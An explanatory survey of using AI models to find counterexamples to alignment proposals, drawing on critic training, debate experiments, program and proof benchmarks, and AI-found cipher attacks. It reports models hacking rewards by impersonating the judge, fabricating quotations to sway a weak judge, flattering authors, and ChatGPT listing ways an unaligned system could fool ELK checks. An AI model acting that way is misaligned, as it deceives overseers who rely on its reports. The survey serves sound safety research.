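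Several different models should have fewer blind spots in common. Drucker and Mahowald's mixed group did worse than a single model, but the comparison is a poor test of mixing. Their model judge accepted 21% of the counterexamples when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random, and 36% when Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone. Opus was probably more capable than the other models, and it was also the judge. The mixed chains also ran for 50 rounds instead of 10, so more of their counterexamples came from the late rounds, where valid ones are rare. A fair comparison would use models of similar strength, chains of equal length and an outside judge.

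### Training a critic

Researchers can also train a model to find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts. People who had the models' help found about 50% more flaws. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could state the flaw. They found no clear trend of larger models closing the gap between the two abilities, so a model may recognise flaws that it doesn't state.

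CriticGPT followed two years later. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

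Planting bugs made critiques easier to rank because the right answer was known. Something similar might work for alignment proposals. A researcher could take a repaired proposal, remove the repair, and see whether the breaker finds the counterexample that made the repair necessary. ARC's contest would supply some repaired proposals, but far fewer examples than OpenAI collected.

Li and colleagues got around the shortage of data by generating about 575,000 practice problems automatically and checking the answers with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They also gave partial credit. In the example about primes, a counterexample must be prime, even and no greater than 2. A candidate scored 0.8 if the model proved that it was a counterexample and 0.2 if the model proved that it broke the dropped condition. The number 2 could therefore score 1.0, while 1 could score 0.2 and 9 would score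 nothing. With partial credit, the models solved about 49% of validation problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% without it. On 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, their model solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best of the other models they tested solved 127.

Rewarding a critic is much harder when no program can check its reasoning. As *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out, a critic that guesses whether an answer is flawed will be right half the time, and may then receive full reward for a nonsensical explanation. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the criticized model acts on it, and the targeted part of the answer improves. This reward suits writing advice better than breaking proposals, because the most valuable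 counterexample may be one that no builder can repair, and it would receive no reward.

The experiment closest to the builder–breaker game comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to solve mathematics problems as the builder and to criticise the solutions as the breaker. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the builder's final answer was right. The builder earned the fraction of votes in its favour, *r*, and the breaker earned 1 − *r*. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

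Without a breaker, the builder learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and accuracy fell while reward rose. Adding a breaker raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high as training continued. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the breaker closed about 45% of the gap from 72.6%.

The breaker's output was less encouraging. Early in training, it often accepted solutions as correct. By the end it rarely did, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that the builder had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the breaker routinely made up quotations and easily swayed the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques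 to 150 words or fewer. The limit kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error, and many ELK failure stories would hardly fit within it.

Kenton and colleagues could recognise the bluffs because they knew the answers to the mathematics problems they used. A breaker trained on alignment proposals would also face a judge weaker than the AI systems in its counterexamples, but the researchers would have no known answers to check those counterexamples against.

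### Trials on alignment proposals

The published attempts to break alignment proposals with language models are informal. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which judges compare the models' counterexamples with those of human breakers.

The most direct example is a reply to a forum post. In the post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) argued that people who don't understand alignment can't hand it over to an AI, because they wouldn't notice when the work had failed. A commenter pasted about eight paragraphs of the ELK problem description into ChatGPT and asked for solutions. ChatGPT suggested training the system to explain its actions, testing the sensors in staged scenarios, and using counterfactual reasoning to find situations in which the AI would have an incentive to interfere with the sensors. The commenter then asked how an unaligned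 SmartVault might defeat these measures. ChatGPT replied that it could give false explanations, tamper with the sensors, craft inputs to fool the checks, or appear aligned while pursuing its own goals.

The commenter offered this as a proof of principle and didn't think any of it was new. None of it is a counterexample by ARC's rules, because the prompt assumed that the system was unaligned and none of the answers explains why training would produce such a system. The false explanations come closest. If people reward explanations they find convincing, a system that predicts what will convince them can get a perfect score, which makes it a kind of human simulator, but ChatGPT didn't make this argument.

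Another forum post describes a thought experiment, never run, in which a user asks a model for an ELK solution that Paul Christiano couldn't find anything wrong with. The model would be the builder and Christiano the breaker. The model would learn to predict text, then to solve problems with checkable answers by reasoning in English, while people rated the reasoning and checks looked for plans to deceive anyone. Finally, the user would ask it to reason its way to the ELK solution. The post's author expected disaster before any promising proposal reached Christiano, because good behaviour in training might not carry over to a superhuman system, and because rewarding reasoning that looks safe makes it a less faithful record of how the model gets its answers.

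In everyday work, Demski (2024), in *LLMs for Alignment Research*, found language models helpful for programming but useless for mathematical and philosophical safety research. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, still valued them only as a sounding board. When asked to solve a technical problem, they produced proofs that looked plausible but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps, and the newer models' mistakes took longer to find. Those models are now well out of date. Current ones are far better at proofs, but nobody has measured whether they are also better at failure stories.

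In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that ARC's researchers now use AI extensively in their technical work and that ARC is hiring someone to automate more of it. But he warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop". Anthropic has gone further with automation, using Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that each try to fix one alignment failure. They work on failures that a benchmark can measure, such as deception, which Anthropic contrasts with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

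### Agreeing with the author

A language model may praise a proposal instead of attacking it. In the comments under Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, one researcher described showing a theoretical model to an AI and getting a sycophantic reply that didn't mention a key conceptual confusion. Demski suspects that current training methods encourage this by rewarding answers that people find convincing.

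The obvious ways to avoid flattery are to present the proposal as someone else's and to ask how it fails rather than whether it does. Saunders and colleagues went further and made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect. The model separately scored whether the answer had a flaw and whether the critique was good. Without a second score of this kind, a model forced to object just invents flaws instead of flattering. Kenton and colleagues' reward stopped the breaker from conceding, but also taught it to object to correct solutions.

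### A named flaw and a clean verdict

The same researcher pointed out an asymmetry that better prompts don't remove. A person can usually check an AI's claim that something specific is missing from a theory, but has nothing to check if the AI answers that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have similar problems: engineers can test a new network architecture that an AI suggests, but they also have to find ways to get its best suggestions. Another commenter proposed two more modest goals, that the AI should mention the considerations it knows about and that it shouldn't be much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that even the first goal may be hard to meet.

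Planted flaws would give a rough idea of how often a breaker misses something, but repeated clean verdicts are easy to overrate. Suppose that half of all proposals have a fatal flaw, and that a breaker misses 60% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. (All the figures here are invented.) After one clean verdict, the chance that the proposal is flawed falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

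Suppose a proposal has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the breaker misses 60% of planted flaws in a single run. If ten runs miss flaws independently and all find nothing, the chance that the proposal is flawed falls to about 0.6%. But the breaker may miss the same 60% of flaws in every run, in which case the chance is still 37.5% after ten clean verdicts. Testing it once on planted flaws wouldn't show which case applies, because the expected miss rate is the same in both.

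## Flaws with a known right answer: programs, proofs and ciphers

Measuring how often a breaker misses a flaw is much easier when someone already knows the flaw or a computer can confirm a new one. This is true of competition programs, mathematical conjectures and ciphers, but mostly not of alignment proposals. Models have also improved so quickly at breaking programs, conjectures and ciphers that results from early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest.

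### Wrong programs

Contestants on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, write programs that must give the right output for every permitted input. *Can Language Models Falsify?* introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs submitted to contests in 2024 and January 2025. The model received the problem and an incorrect program, and had to write code that printed an input on which the program failed. A script checked that the input was permitted (the condition H), and the researchers then compared the incorrect program's output with a correct program's.

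The best of the five models, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.6% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve almost 49% of the same problems from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the researchers chose hard targets. They preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before a human competitor found an input that broke them, and they discarded 58 that failed on random inputs. Adding a correct program to the prompt raised o3-mini's score only to 9.3%, or about two more programs.

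Searching with a reliable checker helped more. In one version, the model wrote one program to generate random inputs and another, slow but simple, to compute the right outputs. A search then ran until the incorrect program's output differed from the simple one's. About 35% of these searches ended in a false counterexample, usually because the model's simple program was wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct program instead, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the highest they reported, although the model could solve only about 11% of the problems. An ELK breaker has no correct reporter to search against, so it must rely on its own idea of the right answer, as the models did in the first version.

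REFUTE's published scores are for models that are now nearly two years old. CryptanalysisBench, a newer benchmark released in July 2026 by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and several other institutions, contains 191 related tasks in cryptography. According to The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in its harder tier. These results show that successful attacks are no longer rare, but the benchmark doesn't test cipher design, so we can't tell from them whether models are now as good at breaking as at solving.

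### Naming the flaw

Saunders and colleagues' results suggested that a model may recognise a flaw without stating it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately. They collected long worked answers in subjects including medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts marked the errors. Some were a model's own mistakes, and people or models had inserted others on purpose.

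Eight models, the newest from May 2025, first had to tell correct answers from flawed ones and then identify the flaw. Another model judged whether each description of a flaw matched the expert's. The table gives the best score any model achieved. The first column of scores uses F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model accepts flawed answers or rejects correct ones.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the flaw | Comparison for naming |
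|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human expert) |
| Arguments with the right verdict and a wrong reason | not measured | 40% | 26% (human expert) |

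On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaws. Naming flaws matters for ELK because ARC has not yet accepted any proposal, so a breaker that rejects every one has a perfect record. We can judge whether it understands the proposals only by the flaws it names.

The last row of the table is closest to this situation. Each argument in it reaches the right verdict on a program but misidentifies the program's flaw or finds fault with it for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues found that models and people often missed the mistake when the conclusion was correct. The low human score may also mean that experts disagree about how to describe such mistakes, so 40% is a rough figure. But someone who already believes that a proposal will fail could easily accept a bad explanation of why it fails in the same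 way.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

Some mathematical counterexamples are as easy to check as a failing program. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, shows whether the map can be undone near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the entire map.

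Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample maps three complex numbers to three others. As monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* explains, its determinant is always −2, but three different inputs give the same output. The map therefore has no inverse. A reader can check this without knowing how the model found the counterexample, by differentiating the polynomials to confirm the determinant and substituting the three inputs to confirm that their outputs match.

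The invariant subspace problem needed a harder kind of counterexample. The problem is whether every linear operator, which maps vectors to vectors, keeps some smaller part of its space within itself. The answer is yes when the space has a finite number of dimensions, two or more. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that a linear transformation of a complex space of this kind always has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only rescales, so it maps the line through that vector into itself.

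With infinitely many dimensions there may be no eigenvector. For example, the operator that moves every entry of an infinite list of numbers one place to the right and puts a zero at the front never merely rescales a nonzero list. But it turns lists that begin with zero into other lists that begin with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every operator on a complex Hilbert space (which has lengths and angles, and includes the limits of its converging sequences) has an invariant subspace, provided the operator can't stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning that it contains its own limits, and the zero vector alone and the whole space don't count.

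Applying the operator *T* repeatedly to a nonzero vector *x* gives *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. All the vectors that one can build from these by scaling and adding, or approach as closely as one likes, form a closed subspace that *T* maps into itself. In a counterexample, this subspace is the whole space for every nonzero *x*. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built such operators on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, and left the Hilbert space case open.

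On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a Hilbert space counterexample that an internal Claude model had found. The operator combines many small shifting blocks, coupled so that no starting vector stays within a smaller closed subspace. This claim covers every starting vector, so testing a few cannot confirm it. The counterexample therefore comes with a proof, which Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed, and the release included a version in Lean.

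*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which passed three proof checkers. The auditors also unpacked the definitions in the formal statement to confirm that it concerned a Hilbert space, because counterexamples in Banach spaces have been known for decades. They then deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed. This change makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as it should. Meanwhile, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote out the construction for human readers.

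A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 didn't state the theorem in the accompanying paper.

The Lean proof contradicts two earlier informal arguments. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that every operator on a Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Arguments about ELK are usually much less precise than these papers, and there is nothing like the Lean proof to show when they are wrong.

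### The attack on HAWK

A cipher's designers, like an alignment proposal's, claim that something bad won't happen even if a clever opponent tries to cause it. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign messages that anyone can verify with a public key. Its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had reached the third round.

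HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It starts with a highly structured lattice and hides the structure with a transformation. The public key describes the transformed lattice, and an attacker who works out how to undo the transformation can sign messages as if they held the secret key.

A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving it that leaves it looking the same. Every lattice has some obvious symmetries, such as reflecting each point through the origin, but these don't help an attacker. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a less obvious symmetry would let an attacker recover the key by working in a lattice of about half the dimension, but they didn't show that an attacker could find one in HAWK.

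Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on HAWK that uses the public key to build a second lattice in which the hidden symmetry appears as one of the shortest vectors. Finding short vectors is usually hard, but this lattice is almost as regular as a cubic grid, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, had already published a method that works well on such grids. Once the attacker has the symmetry, van Gent and Pulles's method gives the key. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that the reduction works without unproved assumptions. For HAWK-512, the hardest step is finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions.

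Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. The human operator, who wasn't an expert in lattices, mostly gave project-management advice. One copy investigated the key idea and rejected it as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. Relying on the first copy's judgement could have lost the project its best result, and using a model to discard weak failure stories carries the same risk.

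Anthropic estimated that the attack cuts the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For HAWK-512, which its designers intended for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, so an attack is still impractical. The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve. The exponents fall by less than half, although people often describe the result as halving HAWK's strength.

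The attack on HAWK-256 was straightforward to check. Anthropic's code recovers a working secret key from a public key, signs a message with it, and confirms that NIST's reference program accepts the signature. Recovering the key takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Anthropic told HAWK's team about the attack in June. The Hacker News reported that the team confirmed the attack's effect on the lattice problem and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published.

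The designers could have repaired HAWK by doubling its parameters, but the repaired scheme would have been too inefficient to compete. Repairs to ELK proposals must also leave them efficient enough to compete.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come close and that choosing the right direction is harder than taking the last step. So the HAWK result is good evidence that a model can complete an attack when people have published most of the pieces. ARC's list of world features might similarly help a model attack a new ELK proposal.

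### When nobody can run the attack

The second result in Anthropic's announcement, which was much harder to check, concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Mythos found a calculation whose result stays the same across 256 possible guesses, so an attacker doesn't have to try each one. Together with other improvements, this made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can carry it out.

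Anthropic's researchers ran a full attack on a much smaller cipher with a similar design, measured parts of the attack on real seven-round AES, and calculated the rest. The model had the idea within a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves the method was correct, although they were learning the subject as they went. ELK's failure stories are even harder to check, because no superhuman predictor exists yet, so nobody can measure even parts of one.

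The AES work also shows that a model's failure to find a flaw can be weak evidence that none exists. In early runs, Claude said of one search that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude rewrote its instructions to look for new ideas. Repeating the early runs would probably have produced the same result, because Claude had assumed from the start that the problem was hopeless. A model might easily assume the same about finding a flaw in a famous researcher's alignment proposal.

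A less famous case more closely resembles the arguments in alignment proposals. In June 2026 four cryptographers published a different attack on HAWK that they called a guessing game. They argued that it would recover the key in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow only moderately with the size of the key. Their argument relied on four assumptions that they considered very plausible but hadn't proved or tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to implement the attack step by step, with perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours.

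The attack makes random guesses until one passes all its tests. At dimension 8, 17 of 2,467 guesses succeeded at the stage under suspicion, and at dimension 16 none of 51 did. The second result is very weak evidence by itself, because 51 guesses would have produced no successes about 70% of the time even if the success rate hadn't changed. Better evidence came from counting the classes a guess could fall into, only one of which is useful. The fourth assumption implied that doubling the dimension should roughly halve the chance of success, but the average number of classes rose about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. Unless the guesses favour the useful class, the attack soon becomes impractical as the dimension grows. Cong Ling, one of the four cryptographers, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had found one of the assumptions invalid.

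In Demski's terms, Saarinen was attacking an assumption, so the models didn't have to invent a whole failure story. They helped turn a vague assumption into something a computer could count, and it failed. Someone could try the same approach, at least in toy worlds, on the assumptions behind an ELK proposal, such as the claim that a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator.

Whether a result counts as a break can also depend on which claim is being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems used in current cryptographic standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that larger keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than people had believed, but that at today's key sizes the new attack needs vastly more computation than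 the old ones. The attack therefore undermines a claim about how security grows with key size, but does not yet threaten the standards in practice. ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty also works only above a certain size.

### Formal claims in alignment theory

A few parts of alignment theory are precise enough for checks like these. The Alignment Research Center's estimators for randomly chosen networks are programs, so anyone can compare their accuracy with that of sampling. A model could search for a type of network on which an estimator does worse than sampling, and a computer could confirm the result.

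This would defeat one estimator but not the matching sampling principle, which says that a good enough estimator exists for every architecture. To refute the principle, a breaker would need an architecture and a proof that no mechanistic estimator matches sampling on it. The invariant subspace counterexample similarly paired an operator with a proof about every closed subspace. But "mechanistic", unlike "closed subspace", has no exact definition, so if a breaker ruled out every estimator under one definition, the builder could choose another.

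Theorems about debate are easier targets. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and the theorems state conditions under which honest arguments win. These conditions can describe exactly what the debaters and the judge can compute, so a model could look for a gap in the proof, or for a debate that meets all the conditions but that the dishonest side still wins. A proof checker couldn't verify whether real judges meet the conditions. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment probably wouldn't meet them, since it was fooled by made-up quotations.

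Even in ELK, a computer could check part of the argument about complexity. If a breaker writes a short human simulator for a toy world, anyone can run it and measure its length, which proves a simulator of that length exists. Showing that the direct translator must be longer is much harder, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. The breaker needs a proof that covers every possible translator.

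## Counterexamples to definitions in ordinary language

ARC didn't formally define "knows", and a computer can't settle what the word means, though it can measure the length of a reporter. Most alignment proposals depend on everyday words like this somewhere. Philosophers have long tested definitions of such words by looking for cases where they fail. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would pay the debt but wouldn't be just.

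Definitions of "knows" have also met counterexamples. One definition is that knowledge is a true belief held for good reasons. A person who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago may have a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that this is knowledge. ARC's checklist gets this case right because one of its criteria is whether good performance depends on tracking the thing in question, and a stopped clock doesn't track the time. A breaker could look for counterexamples to the checklist too.

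In 2025, *Can Language Models Falsify?* described testing models on natural-language claims as future work. Drucker and Mahowald have since tested models on definitions, with repeated rounds of attack and repair.

### How the experiment worked

Drucker and Mahowald borrowed the Counterexample Game from philosophy graduate students, who play it to pass the time. They used ten nouns and ten verbs as concepts, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend".

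In the self-play version, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the attacks and the repairs. Each concept had six separate chains of ten rounds, for a total of 1,200 cycles. The version with a mixed group of three models had six chains of 50 rounds per concept, for a total of 6,000 cycles. In half the chains of each version, the models had access to the earlier rounds.

Opus then judged all the self-play counterexamples and 1,800 of the mixed ones. A valid counterexample showed that a definition was either too broad, including something that didn't belong, or too narrow, excluding something that did. A counterexample was invalid if the definition already gave the right answer or the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) applied the same scheme to 60 self-play counterexamples from early rounds, without knowing which round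 each came from.

### Poker, neighbours and make-believe

One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". Opus's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game at all. All five people and the model judge accepted it, since poker is still a game when the player is miserable. The counterexample doesn't depend on a strained reading of the definition.

A definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The people and the judge all rejected the counterexample because "close" is relative, and two miles can be close in the countryside. The breaker had treated "close" as a fixed distance. A breaker can easily make the same mistake with an alignment proposal, by giving a vague word a stricter meaning than the builder intended and refuting the stricter version.

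Another proposed counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this isn't a game, so a definition that excludes it is correct to do so. The fifth thought it could plausibly be one. Opus accepted the counterexample, appealing to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. The disagreement was about whether the word applied, not about what the children were doing. ARC's rules would reject a failure story like this as a borderline case.

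The people sometimes split more evenly. One definition was that to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition already handled it. The fifth thought the definition was ambiguous, because it could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that the thing was wrong. A dispute like this would still be useful to someone writing a proposal, since it shows which sentence to rewrite.

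### Fewer valid attacks, longer definitions

The people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus, the judge, accepted 60%. Of the 300 individual human verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. The people agreed with about 47% of Opus's acceptances and 90% of its rejections, so its acceptances need a second look much more than its rejections do.

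The people also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people. It was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict, but a majority is steadier than any one rater. It ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual people.

Drucker and Mahowald used the judge's verdicts to track the chains, treating its validity rates as upper limits on what people would accept. In self-play, the judge rated 69% of the first attacks valid. The rate was 42–50% for the next two rounds and 17–30% for the last five. In the mixed chains, it fell from 48% at the start to 9% by the fiftieth round.

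The definitions in the mixed chains grew from 11 words to 95. Opus also rated the definitions from 1 to 5. Their conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7, while their accuracy score rose a little over the first two rounds and then stayed flat. Seeing the earlier rounds didn't help any more in the mixed chains than it had in self-play.

Some concepts were much easier to attack than others. The judge accepted 55% of the self-play attacks on "neighbour" and 52% of those on "forgive" as valid, compared with 15% for "cheat" and 12% for "mistake". These differences were fairly consistent across separate chains, so they probably weren't due to chance. A low rate could mean that the definition is good or that the breaker can't find what is wrong with it. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may start with decent definitions of lying, consent and knowledge because philosophers have written so much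 about them.

### Why the attacks got worse

The share of valid attacks kept falling long after the definitions' accuracy scores had stopped rising. This is evidence against the explanation that the definitions had improved until few counterexamples were left. But a single model assigned the scores on a five-point scale, which could miss small improvements.

Models tend to repair definitions by listing exceptions, which can make later counterexamples less informative. Suppose a builder defines a game as an activity done for fun, and a breaker points to a professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. The builder could add "or for money", but the definition would then cover accountancy, and the next repair would have to exclude office work. After a few such repairs, the breaker is mostly attacking the wording of the latest exception, and even a valid counterexample reveals little about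 games. The philosopher Bernard Suits instead defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This definition includes the unhappy poker player, who is trying to win chips under rules that forbid just taking them, and excludes the accountant.

Drucker and Mahowald also tracked which ideas each definition contained. A model drew up between 12 and 16 criteria for each concept and marked which ones each version required. The requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just have knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain, so later repairs undid earlier ones. Giving up resentment stayed in almost every definition of forgiving. Yet attacks on "forgive" succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on "expert", perhaps partly because a definition that keeps changing is harder to attack.

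The rules of the experiment probably made things worse. The breaker had to produce a counterexample every round, even when it had no good ones left, and the builder had to revise the definition whether or not the counterexample was valid. The judge accepted 36% of the self-play attacks, so more than six in ten repairs answered an objection that Opus itself later rejected. In the mixed chains, it was nearly eight in ten. Such repairs make the definition longer without fixing anything. ARC's builder, by contrast, can reply that a failure story is inconsistent and leave the proposal unchanged. A fairer test of the loop would let the breaker pass and have a judge check each counterexample before the builder revises the definition.

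Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the definitions may grow partly because models treat length as a sign of quality. If so, rewarding short repairs might help.

### From everyday concepts to alignment proposals

Alignment proposals, like these definitions, use ordinary language and are meant to cover every case, so one good counterexample is enough to defeat them. In both cases, no program can decide whether a counterexample is good, and the builder can always add an exception instead of rethinking the idea.

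Some general statements remain useful despite their exceptions, as "birds can fly" does for someone who knows about penguins. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) describes a system that automatically generated 6,297 exceptions to about 650 everyday generalisations, or nearly ten each. A builder who claims only that a training method usually works is making a claim more like these, so the breaker has to show that the exceptions are common or disastrous. Under ARC's worst-case standard, a single counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal.

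The percentages are less likely to carry over to alignment proposals. Any competent speaker can say whether poker is a game, but nobody has comparable intuitions about what training would do to a superhuman predictor, so judges of ELK stories may disagree even more. But a proposal describes a mechanism, so a breaker can reason step by step from the training loss to a bad reporter, which it can't do with a word like "friend". Breakers might therefore keep finding valid attacks for longer.

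The experiment has other limits. Its only model judge was Opus 4.5, which also wrote the self-play attacks and is now well behind the best models. There were also no human players for comparison. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers improve their definitions over long periods, but we don't know how people would do in ten quick rounds, and their attacks might get worse too.

### Repairs that aren't just exceptions

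When counterexamples arrive one at a time, it is tempting to list each one as an exception. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), a model has to write a regular expression, a pattern that matches some strings of text and not others, while a teacher supplies strings that the pattern gets wrong. If the pattern should match any even number of a's, a model could add each missed string to a list, which would fit every case so far but fail on the next one. A pattern that means "zero or more pairs of a's" would always work.

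The prompts instruct the model to explain what was wrong with its last attempt and to prefer simpler patterns. The loop also checks each new pattern against the counterexamples collected so far. A builder could similarly keep every accepted failure story and review them all after each repair, though a judge would have to do the checking.

Counterexamples don't have to be perfect when a program can check the repair. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) reports a test on 118 hard cases in which an attempted repair had failed a program verifier. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 39.0% of the cases with counterexamples from a model trained to write them, compared with 31.4% with a baseline method's diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4 improved from 11.9% to 19.5%, and Qwen3-Coder by only two cases. Nobody had to prove the counterexamples correct, because the verifier rejected any repair that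 didn't work. In the Counterexample Game, by contrast, a bad attack led to a needless repair that nothing removed.

Recursive debate is a good example of a proposal repaired by changing its central mechanism. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can settle the remaining claim. The counterexample is a dishonest debater who breaks an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even knowing it exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes who has to find the error, rather than banning particular kinds of hard claim, as a builder might try.

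In the prover-estimator version of debate, the opponent (the estimator) gives each claim a probability. The first debater (the prover) must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the repair requires an honest prover to be able to find an argument that doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose an argument needs a hundred independent claims to be true. If the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%, so a correct argument may lose. This makes the method less useful but preserves safety, because a dishonest prover still can't expect to win with a fragile argument.

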